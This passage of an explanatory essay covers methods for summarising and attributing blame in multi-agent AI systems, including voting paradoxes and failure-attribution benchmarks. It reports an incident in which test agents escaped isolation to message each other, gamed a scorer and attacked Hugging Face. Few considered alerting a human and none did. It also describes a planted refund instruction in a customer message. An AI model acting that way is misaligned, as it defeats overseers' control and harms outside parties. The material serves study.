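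The most active 1% of those agents also wrote 47.7% of the texts. Almost half of a random sample of texts would therefore come from them, compared with 1% of a random sample of agents. An analyst who wants to describe "the typical agent" has to sample agents, while one who wants to know what a reader sees has to sample texts. (Neither study could tell which agents were acting on their own and which were following a person's directions.)

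The best-known reversal of this kind is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison points one way in every subgroup and the other way in the combined data. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) notes that the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951, didn't consider it a paradox. Here is an example with agents that run on two different models:

| Tasks | Successes, model X | Successes, model Y |
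|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Model X does better on easy tasks and on hard tasks, but worse overall, because its agents had more of the hard ones. If a dispatcher assigned the tasks, the separate rows give the fairer comparison. But if all the tasks started out easy and X's agents made many of them hard by putting them off, the separate rows would hide that weakness, and the overall figure would be fairer. The table is the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know why X's agents had more hard tasks.

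*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes a related case, Yule's association paradox, in which two things are unrelated in every subgroup but related in the combined data. On Moltbook, for example, token posts are short and rarely get comments, so longer posts would seem to attract more comments even if length made no difference within either group.

### From groups to individuals

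If teams with more agents of one type fail more often, it's tempting to conclude that those agents are the ones failing. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed how unreliable this inference is, using the US census of 1930. He calculated the correlation between two characteristics for individual people, and then the correlation between the percentages of people with those characteristics in each state and in each of nine large regions:

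| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In the first row, the figures for states and regions greatly exaggerate the relationship among individuals. In the second, they have the wrong sign. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This can happen if immigrants settle mostly where the rest of the population is unusually literate.

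A correlation between states uses only each state's totals, and many different combinations of individuals can produce the same totals. Robinson also explained that larger areas usually give stronger correlations because merging areas hides more of the variation between people inside them, which usually outweighs the other effects of merging. An analyst who compares departments instead of small teams could therefore find a stronger pattern in the same agents.

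Data on groups can still be the right evidence for a question about groups. In a later reanalysis described by Harvard Medical School, public health researchers accepted Robinson's calculations but thought others had drawn too broad a lesson from them. Individual data can mislead too, as the agents' first picks did in the naming game.

When language models imitate survey respondents, their accuracy about the group can also differ from their accuracy about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) compares people with "digital twins", models that predict how particular people would answer. In an experiment on framing (how the wording of a choice affects people's decisions), the effect was 0.761 standard deviations for people and 0.941 for their twins. The twins roughly reproduced the group's behaviour but revealed almost nothing about its members, since the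 correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.003 after adjustment for other factors. In the experiment with the highest correlation (0.260), the overall effect went in opposite directions for people and their twins.

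## Can behaviour summaries and stated reasons be merged into one account?

An operator who sends robots into a damaged building would often get more use from a short description of what the robots did, in what order and who worked with whom than from scores. If one central program controls all the robots, its records already show their joint actions. But when each robot acts on its own observations, somebody has to build the description from several incomplete logs. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the result may be incomplete or include behaviour that doesn't exist.

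The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose three robots enter a burning building with one trapped victim. In every mission, one robot rescues the victim and the other two fight the fire. Each robot is equally likely to be the rescuer, so each fights the fire in two missions out of three. A summary that combines every robot's most common behaviour would show all three fighting the fire and nobody rescuing the victim, which never happens.

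### Merging logs into one order of tasks

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid this mistake by merging the logs of one mission at a time. Here is an example with three robots that have no shared clock:

| Robot | Tasks in the order it completed them |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clear rubble, rescue victim |
| 2 | Check stairs, rescue victim, put out fire |
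| 3 | Restore power, put out fire |

The method creates one node for each task and lists the robots that completed it. Robots 1 and 2 share the rescue node, which shows that they worked together. The method then draws an arrow from each task in a robot's log to the next task in that log, and deletes any arrow that is already implied by a longer chain. The result is a Hasse diagram, a standard way to draw an order in which some pairs of items have no fixed sequence.

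In the example, clearing the rubble and checking the stairs both come before the rescue, and the rescue and restoring the power both come before putting out the fire. No log shows whether the power came back before or after the rescue, so the diagram doesn't order those two tasks. Five tasks can be done in 120 orders, and the diagram allows eight of them.

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram of a single mission is correct, meaning that no path through it contradicts the order in any robot's log, and complete, meaning that every robot's whole log appears along some path. Some of the eight orders may still be impossible in practice, for instance if the robots needed light for the rescue. Each task also needs its own label. If a robot recharges, makes a delivery and recharges again, and both visits to the charger have the same label, the arrows form a loop and no longer show the order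 of the tasks.

Since missions differ, the researchers suggest simulating many of them and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. They tested the method in four simulated grid worlds and compared it with a display that puts a separate flow chart for each agent side by side:

| Setting | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in one merged diagram | Nodes in the separate charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
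| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 |

The comparison is biased towards the merged diagrams, because each covers one episode while the separate charts cover 100. In search and rescue, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so showing them all would take 800 nodes, and there is no most frequent one to show instead.

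However, the merged version did help people. In a study, 20 participants answered six questions with each display, such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always had to come before another. They got an average of 4.25 answers right with the merged summaries and 3.1 with the separate charts. They also rated the merged summaries as more complete, but not as significantly better on the other six scales, which included satisfaction and trust.

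### Answering "when", "why not" and "what"

Boggess and colleagues also use the diagrams to answer questions. For a "when" question, such as "When do Robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?", the program collects diagrams from many simulated episodes and finds the rescue in each. It treats tasks that come earlier in the diagram as conditions that are certain, and tasks with no fixed order relative to the rescue as conditions that are uncertain. A standard algorithm then looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the situations in which the rescue happens from the others, and a template turns the formula into text. In the example, the answer would be that the robots must clear the rubble and check the stairs first, and may need to restore the power.

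For a "why not" question, the program compares the user's description of a situation in which the task didn't happen with the successful cases. For example, if only the rubble has been cleared, the missing conditions are checking the stairs and possibly restoring the power. For a "what" question, the program lists the tasks that come directly after the one in question, then those with no fixed order. After the rescue, for example, the robots put out the fire and may also restore the power.

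The evidence does not justify the word "must". The logs show that the robots always cleared the rubble before the rescue, but they might do this only because the rubble is closer to the door. To find out whether the rescue requires clearing the rubble, someone would have to run the mission with the rubble left in place.

The amount of uncertainty varies a lot between settings. For "when" questions in search and rescue, the answers contained 9 certain and 2 uncertain conditions, compared with 54 conditions when the researchers explained each agent separately and pooled the results. In the warehouse, the answers contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, which accurately describes four robots that work almost independently but is not usable for planning a delivery.

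In a second study, 21 people used the explanations to predict what robots would do. For each of the three types of question, they answered significantly more questions correctly with the merged explanations than with the pooled ones, and the average improvement was more than two standard deviations. They also rated the merged explanations higher on all seven scales and didn't take longer to answer. Part of this large effect comes from the study's design, because some questions asked which tasks *could* happen next or offered "maybe" as an answer, and the pooled explanations couldn't express uncertainty.

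### A summary that agents can carry out

A Hasse diagram records tasks, so it needs a list of them first. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from raw actions such as "move north" or "attack enemy 1". It records 1,000 episodes of a trained team and stores them in a type of neural network that groups similar joint actions and similar episodes. To summarise an episode, it divides the episode into intervals, averages the actions within each one, keeps only the actions that at least two agents took, and merges consecutive intervals that look the same.

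For four tanks in the video game StarCraft II, this produced an eight-step plan. The tanks move away from the enemy, spread out, move away again and advance. They then destroy the four enemy tanks one at a time, all firing at the same target.

Wai and colleagues tested this summary by having the tanks follow it as a script. The tanks won 93.2% of their games, compared with 93.7% under the original policy. They then altered the script to see which parts mattered. Changing one of the directions in which the tanks spread out lowered the win rate to 88.1%, and changing a later movement as well lowered it to 69.9%. When the tanks did not spread out at all, they won 19.8%. Few explanations of group behaviour have been tested for faithfulness this directly.

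The test is narrow, though. The researchers list this scenario as having little randomness, so a fixed script can do well. They also summarised two tasks in which objects start in random places, but they report no test of those summaries as scripts. Even in the tank game, the script doesn't respond to observations as the trained agents do. It shows which sequence of actions is enough to win, but it doesn't show what the tanks would do if the enemy attacked from the other side.

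The rule that drops an action unless two agents take it can also remove a team's most important member from the summary. In the courier team, a threshold of two would keep only the lookouts' shared action, "keep watch", and drop the courier's. Lowering the threshold to one would keep the courier's action, but also every stray movement.

In a survey, 31 people watched recordings of the tanks with and without the explanations. Their median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. They were also asked to rate whether the explanation was accurate, which viewers of a short recording can hardly judge. The win rates are much better evidence of accuracy.

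### Asking a simulator why

Neither method can show an operator why an agent acted as it did. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that looks for causes by changing the situation. A user asks a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" A language model then uses a driving simulator to add or remove a vehicle, force one to act differently, or look up what one was doing at a certain moment. The model drafts an explanation after each simulation and writes the final version after at most ten rounds.

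In this example's simulations, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 was absent or didn't merge in front of it, so the explanation gave vehicle 1 as the cause. Unlike a replay of recorded actions, the simulation lets the other vehicles respond to the change.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten traffic scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model rated how well each explanation matched one written by experts. Access to the simulator raised the average rating for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating model also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Its goal predictions improved for four of the five models, but its action predictions improved for only two and got worse for three. The standard errors were about 10 percentage points, so many of these differences could be due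 to chance.

The comparison also favours AXIS because the researchers kept its best-rated explanation from all rounds, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt. Random variation between drafts would therefore raise the AXIS ratings even if the simulator were useless. The study with human judges that Gyevnár and colleagues plan would help, but the baseline should also get several attempts.

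AXIS explains one vehicle at a time, so a group account would still require merging its explanations. Suppose two cars at a junction each wait for the other. Removing either car would let the other drive on, so "it waited because of the other car" is correct for both. Together, the two explanations are circular, and neither includes the fact that the junction has no rule about who goes first.

### When the majority's reasons contradict its decision

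Language-model agents can also state their own reasons, and majority voting seems a natural way to merge them. Voting on feature scores gave wrong results when it ignored how the agents' outputs combined. Voting on reasons has a further problem, because reasons are logically connected to each other and to the decision.

Suppose three agents decide whether to release a software update. They all agree that they should release it only if it fixes the bug (p) and breaks nothing else (q).

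| | p: it fixes the bug | q: it breaks nothing else | p and q: release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although every agent is consistent, the majority is not, because it accepts that the update fixes the bug and breaks nothing else but refuses to release it. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. An auditor who merged the agents' answers line by line might conclude that the group had a hidden motive for holding back a good update, when two agents had different objections.

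This pattern isn't rare. If three agents answered each of the two questions by tossing a coin, it would appear in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers (9.4%). In a very large group it would appear about 25% of the time, because each question would get a majority of yes answers half the time, but only about a quarter of the agents would say yes to both.

In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no better voting rule can remove the problem entirely. They considered groups of two or more members who judge p, q, a compound such as "p and q", and the negations of these statements. Their theorem has three conditions:

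- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of members' judgements, as long as each member's own judgements are complete and logically coherent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a statement depends only on the members' judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No rule that meets these conditions can always give the group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgements are complete if, for each statement under consideration, the group accepts either the statement or its negation. They are deductively closed if the group also accepts every statement under consideration that follows from those it has accepted.

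The three agents show why. Two accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". By anonymity and systematicity, the group has to treat these three statements alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q" to be complete, which is also a contradiction. Adding pairs of agents, one who says yes to both questions and one who says no to both, gives the same result for any larger odd number. If the group has an even number of members, half can accept p and half "not p", and the rule would have to accept both or neither.

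### Voting on the reasons or on the decision

A group can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions. It can vote on p and q separately and derive the rest from those votes. This gives up systematicity, since the judgement on "p and q" no longer depends on what the members think of "p and q". The three agents would release the update, and the official reason would be that it fixes the bug and breaks nothing else, even though only Agent 1 believes both.

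If the group votes only on the decision, it gives up completeness, because it takes no position on p or q. The group would hold the update back without a common reason. Agent 2's reason is "it might break something" and Agent 3's is "it doesn't fix the bug", but a majority rejects each. The most accurate account would be "two agents voted against release, for different reasons".

A group can also require more than two thirds of its members to accept a statement. If each member is consistent, the group cannot accept p, q and "not both" together. If it did, fewer than a third of the members would reject each statement, so at least one member would accept all three and be inconsistent. But with three agents this rule requires unanimity, and the group in the example would reach no judgement on anything. If an orchestrator decides alone, the reasons will be coherent, but they will be the orchestrator's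 rather than the group's.

Voting on the reasons and voting on the decision also produce different error rates. Suppose each agent judges each of the two questions correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the update is good, the group releases it 61% of the time when it votes on the reasons and 49% when it votes on the decision. If the update has exactly one of the two flaws, the group releases it 17% of the time when it votes on the reasons and 11% when it votes on the decision. Voting on the reasons therefore approves more good updates, but voting on the decision is safer when a bad release would do serious harm. Agents that run on the same model will probably share many of their errors, so the real differences could be smaller.

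Someone explaining a past decision can't choose between the two procedures, because the group has already used one of them. If the agents voted on the decision itself, the report shouldn't present the majority's view of p and q as the group's reason. It should give the procedure, the votes and the combinations of reasons that individual agents held.

This assumes that the agents' stated reasons are the ones that moved them. Suppose Agent 2 opposes the update because it was prompted to be cautious, and it only produces an objection to justify its vote. In one run it writes that the update might break something, and in another that the update doesn't fix the bug. It votes no both times, so a group vote on the decision has the same result. But in the second run only one agent in three accepts p, so a group that votes on the reasons now rejects the update, just because the model happened to write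 a different excuse.

A developer can check a stated reason much as AXIS checks a cause. If Agent 2 sees convincing evidence that the update breaks nothing else and still votes no, its stated objection didn't decide its vote.

### One motive for 700 agents

Investigators of a real incident usually have to work without such tests. In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Decoder reported, citing OpenAI, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn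 how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Some of the evidence comes from the agents' situation. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, and they had already found a way to produce the correct answers without solving them. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use to them, while information about the scorer could have been valuable. The messages are further evidence, since most of those sent in the days before the attack were about ways to fool the scorer.

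The rest of the evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working out what to do. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators used a language model to read them. For the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, it recorded every reason that appeared in their reasoning:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
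|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that their task told them to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Separate totals like these can hide how the reasons combine, as the discursive dilemma shows. In this case, at most 3 + 11 + 34 = 48 agents lacked one or more of the three most common reasons, so a majority of at least 52 had all three. But the number of agents that were both looking for credentials and exploring could be anywhere from 10 to 44.

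The totals can't show which motive was the main one, because at least 86 agents mentioned both the scorer and solutions or records. To determine this, METR used a second classification, in which the language model picked one primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. If 15 of the agents in the first group belonged in the second, the two groups would be the same size. METR notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

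Using a language model to read the transcripts also risks bias, as does using one to assign fault from logs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading picture on purpose.

Counting agents also gives leaders and followers equal weight. One of the attack's main coordinators wrote that it hoped to find earlier agents' logs for its own task and to "help broader ecosystem", which is closer to the 30% than to the 60%. Another coordinator was mainly interested in the scorer and replacing the programs that the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no link between Hugging Face and those programs, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out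 of time.

METR reports this variation by giving the minor motives as well as the major ones and quoting agents that disagreed. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another kept going but avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. METR concludes that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, but doesn't give a number of refusals. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. The rest may have had ethical objections or just been busy with their own tasks.

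Some of METR's general statements are less well supported than the one about the scorer. Its summary gives an inclination to help "peers" as a reason agents joined, but only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned this when they joined. The statement that agents knew the attack was outside their task is based on scans of 10 to 30 transcripts. By contrast, METR searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them did so.

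The most defensible one-sentence account would be that, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records, according to a language model that read their reasoning. "The agents wanted to understand the scorer" is shorter and probably true of most of them, but it leaves out a large minority and the source of the judgement.

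A stronger test would be to tell new copies of the agents that the scorer didn't check how they got their answers, which was true. If the scorer was their main concern, most of them should lose interest in Hugging Face. METR couldn't run this test because about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had withdrawn after the incident, even from its own researchers.

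## How often do these methods find the responsible agent when the answer is known?

METR's investigators had no correct answers to check against for the motives of 700 agents, but researchers have labelled the correct answers for smaller failures. In *failure attribution*, a method receives the record of a failed run and has to name the responsible agent and step. Researchers then compare its answer with the label. The deletion tests on simulated crises had no such labels and only measured whether changing the high-scoring actions lowered the risk.

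*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that had to count the films shared by two rankings. At step 12, the agent WebSurfer retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, the agent Assistant compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer* and treated the film just below it as part of the top ten. The answer given at step 19 was five films instead of six. The error is labelled as Assistant's at step 16, since WebSurfer's table was correct and step 19 only repeated the wrong count.

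### What counts as the decisive error

This run comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. The benchmark defines the *decisive error* as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to change. Experts labelled the runs by reading the transcripts and judging what a correction would have done.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead define the responsible step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account whose job it is to catch mistakes. Suppose one agent states a false fact at step 4, and a verifier that should have caught it lets it through at step 6. Correcting step 4 would have saved the run, so under the Who&When definition, the first agent seems to be responsible. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the team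 could still have recovered until step 6. Both answers are defensible, but a method that gives one of them will get no credit on a benchmark that uses the other.

The formal definition also requires every possible continuation to fail. Taken literally, this would move most labels towards the end of the run, because some later agent could always happen to notice the false fact. In practice, the annotators have to decide which agent was supposed to notice it.

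The definition also affects statements about whole groups. Chen and colleagues report that orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system. If the researchers had always blamed the original mistake, they would have assigned some failures to the agents that produced the work instead of the agents that checked it, which could have changed these shares for the same runs.

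### Scores on Who&When

In 2025, GPT-4o identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of the Who&When runs and the right step in about 13% when given whole transcripts. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures labelled through reruns and planted errors, and that model beat the general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%.

The best methods of 2026 do much better. Deng and colleagues have a language model work out which earlier steps each step took information from, list the suspicious steps, trace where each error came from and what it affected, and then choose the decisive error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also traces information between steps, but it adds a check on how each agent used what it received. The check distinguishes an agent that misread a correct source from one that passed on another agent's mistake. Tracing alone gave mixed results, and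 adding the check raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead prompted recent models directly. Judging by their percentages, they tested only about 63 of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 28 of those by a hand-designed team.

| Source | Model | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
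|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | Assembled teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | Hand-designed team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Hand-designed team | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The two tracing methods read the task and the transcript but not the correct answer. None of the methods in the table reran anything. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the last stage of their method counterfactual verification, but in that stage a model only judges whether a repair would have worked. They report a gain of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best on the hand-designed team, which is two of 58 runs.

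Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, named the right agent in 61% of the hand-designed team's runs but the right step in only 7%. A model can score well on agents just by naming one that acts often, so naming the right agent sometimes shows very little understanding.

Step accuracy counts near misses as failures. When GLM-5.2 read each whole transcript once, it named the exact step in 17.9% of the runs but came within one step in 46.7%. This large gap suggests that many of the misses were slips in numbering or disagreements about where an error begins. The result from Guo and colleagues also suggests this. Their model, which picks from a list of steps instead of writing a number, found the exact step in about 42% of the same 184 runs with a single reading.

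The more elaborate method's advantage looks smaller when answers close to the correct step also count. Deng and colleagues' method leads the single reading by 35 points on exact steps, 10 points within one step and 3 points within three steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the single reading is ahead within three steps. The two methods may be almost equally useful to a developer who will read the surrounding messages anyway.

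### The same method on natural and planted errors

*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs. The researchers made each one by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error, so they know where the error is. Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3% of the time on 300 of the text runs, and the right agent 85.4% of the time on the 89 runs they used to score agents. Some runs have more than one accepted answer.

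Guo and colleagues tested one method on both natural and planted errors in Magentic-One, the hand-designed team. Step accuracy was 31.0% for natural errors and 80.9% for planted ones. The same model scored 24.1% and 78.7% with a single reading, so their method isn't the reason for the gap.

Run length explains part of the gap in accuracy between planted and natural errors. Accuracy on planted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps, and most of the natural runs are long. But 56.1% is still 25 points higher than the accuracy on natural errors, so planted errors are probably also easier to recognise. A fault inserted into a run that was going well may stand out more than one that grew out of several doubtful decisions.

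Planting an error can also leave traces unrelated to the failure. In 636 of the 811 planted Magentic-One runs, the only message that differed from its copy in the orchestrator's log was the planted error. Guo and colleagues removed the log field before testing. A method with access to that field could have found most of the errors by comparing each message with its copy.

### What agents saw before they acted

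The transcripts in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but leave out much of what they read, such as their prompts and the messages visible to them at each step. A reader therefore can't tell whether an agent ignored a document or never received it. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the error from the transcript.

They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems with the inputs, the tool results and the system's design included. Their main tests used GPT-4o and gave it the correct answer to the task:

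| Information and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, with tools for searching the record | 54% | 17% |
| Full record, with tools for searching it | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, plus short reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues report that full records raise step accuracy by 76% in relative terms, or 13 percentage points. Two thirds of the answers are still wrong. Without the correct answer to the task, step accuracy with full records falls to 26.1%.

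Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run, 19% for those in the middle third and 52% for those in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible problem until much later, when another agent fails to carry it out.

### Rerunning from a chosen step

Reading a run without rerunning it has the same weakness as imagined removal, because a model has to predict what would have happened. A rerun measures it. For the last row of the table, the researchers replayed a run up to a suspected step, changed the agent's input to prevent the error, and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy by only 3 points. They stopped there, so the test can show that the agents behaved better over those steps, but not that they would have completed the task.

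Shah's Causal Agent Replay redraws one decision many times and does run each replay to the end. In one example, a customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The agent made the decision one step before it sent the money, although the step that sends the money looks responsible.

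Redrawing one decision at a time is misleading when a failure requires two errors. Suppose a wrong payment goes out only if one agent misreads an invoice and a second agent skips a check, and both mistakes are so rare that a redrawn decision is almost always right. If the second agent's mistake is kept, redrawing the first agent's decision lowers the failure rate from 1 to almost 0, so that decision's effect is almost 1. The same holds for the second agent's decision, so the two effects sum to almost 2.

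If every comparison redraws the other agent's decision, the payment almost never goes wrong, whether or not the remaining mistake stays. Each effect is about 0, and so is their sum. The Shapley value averages this situation with the one in which the other agent's decision is kept, and gives each mistake (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The two shares add up to the whole change in the failure rate.

Shah tested this on an artificial case in which both of two steps had to go wrong. The exact total effect was 0.91, which means that a redrawn decision went wrong 30% of the time:

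| Chance that a redrawn decision is wrong | Effect of each, other mistake kept | Effect of each, other decision redrawn | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1 (sum 2) | 0 (sum 0) | 0.5 (sum 1) |
| 0.3 | 0.7 (sum 1.4) | 0.21 (sum 0.42) | 0.455 (sum 0.91) |

The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step that made no difference got about 0. This confirms that the calculation works when the rules of the system are known. Shah reports no score on Who&When or any other set of real failures.

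A benchmark with one label per run couldn't score this answer properly. Correcting either mistake would have stopped the payment, but given the same account of what happened, the three methods assign blame differently. The Who&When definition selects the first mistake because it is earlier. Shah's rule for single decisions selects the latest step with a clear effect, which is the second mistake. The Shapley value splits the blame equally.

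Reruns also depend on restoring the run correctly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a test program at 24 points and continued it with a fixed policy instead of a language model. Tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The restored copies agreed with each other every time but departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one. The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. After that was added, every copy matched the original run.

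The final grade was the same in all these runs, so the experiment doesn't show that such differences would change a verdict, but it does show that comparing restored copies with each other is a poor way to check whether they match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of how often restored runs matched the originals for any rerun method, including Shah's.

### Weak methods or several right answers?

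Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that low scores come mainly from benchmarks that accept only one answer. They asked three experts to read 289 failed runs and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one example, an analyst who expects the team to start with a web search blames a different step from one who thinks it could reasonably start by writing code.

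These figures don't measure how often the experts would disagree about a single decisive error. If all three consider step 16 decisive, and each also marks two minor errors that the others don't, only one of the seven marked steps (14%) has unanimous support, even though the experts agree on the decisive error.

Chen and colleagues asked annotators to name one agent and one step. Agreement between their first answers was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is far from perfect, but much higher than we would expect if ambiguity were the main reason GPT-4o scored 30% on the same benchmark. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the final labels don't show how uncertain the first answers were.

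Agreement between people also depends on how specific the question is. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people classified the source of failures in a software benchmark, where one possible source was a defect in the task itself. Their agreement was 0.929 on a similar scale, and the best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833 against the human labels.

The progress on Who&When is better evidence that the methods were weak. Step accuracy has risen from about 13% to 53% since 2025, although the labels haven't changed. Better methods couldn't have raised accuracy this much if the labels had been mostly arbitrary. Zheng and colleagues also found that models' internal activations contain information missing from their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the assembled teams' runs, but a simple classifier trained on its activations found the step in 48%.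 The classifier learned from labelled runs, so part of its success may come from learning which kinds of steps the annotators tended to blame. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, also train on internal activations and report gains of 5.65 and 9.19 points over the strongest competing method on the two parts of Who&When.

These results don't show how far accuracy could still rise. The gap between natural and planted errors could arise because natural errors are subtler or because their labels are more debatable. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could take each natural failure, correct every plausible step in turn, and let the team finish the task many times after each correction. If only one correction usually led to success, the run would have a single decisive error, and a method that missed it would be wrong. If several corrections worked about equally well, the run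 would have several decisive errors, and a fair benchmark would accept any of them or require a ranking.

In and colleagues already score rankings. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the experts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for a hand-designed team, where random guesses scored 0.13, and 0.79 for automatically assembled teams, where random guesses scored 0.31. Both scores are well above chance, but 0.44 is too low to support their conclusion that the models were never the problem.

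Combining the answers of models from different developers raised the score for the hand-designed team to as much as 0.50. The combined answers are useful for deciding what to look at first, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that adding more models doesn't by itself make an attribution reliable. If all the models lack the same prompt or tool result, they can all make the same mistake.

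### What planted faults can't show about ordinary groups

Benchmarks with planted faults are useful for comparing methods and ruling some out. A method that can't find one inserted error in a short run is unlikely to explain a messier failure. Finding the error is weaker evidence that a method works, because every run in such a benchmark contains a fault and the method only has to locate it. An operator also needs to know whether the method would wrongly identify an agent as responsible in a run where none did anything wrong.

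Adding up the answers across a benchmark can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which harmful instructions reached agents through different channels. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, which makes that channel look the most dangerous. But the benchmark's designers had used it in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found no clear difference between channels. Similarly, a finding that planners cause most failures in a benchmark of planted faults may only reflect where its designers planted them.

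Much group behaviour involves no faulty step, as with the letter bias in the naming game and the test that nobody ran in the sepsis team. Even a method that correctly identified every planted fault would have to name one agent and one step in these cases.

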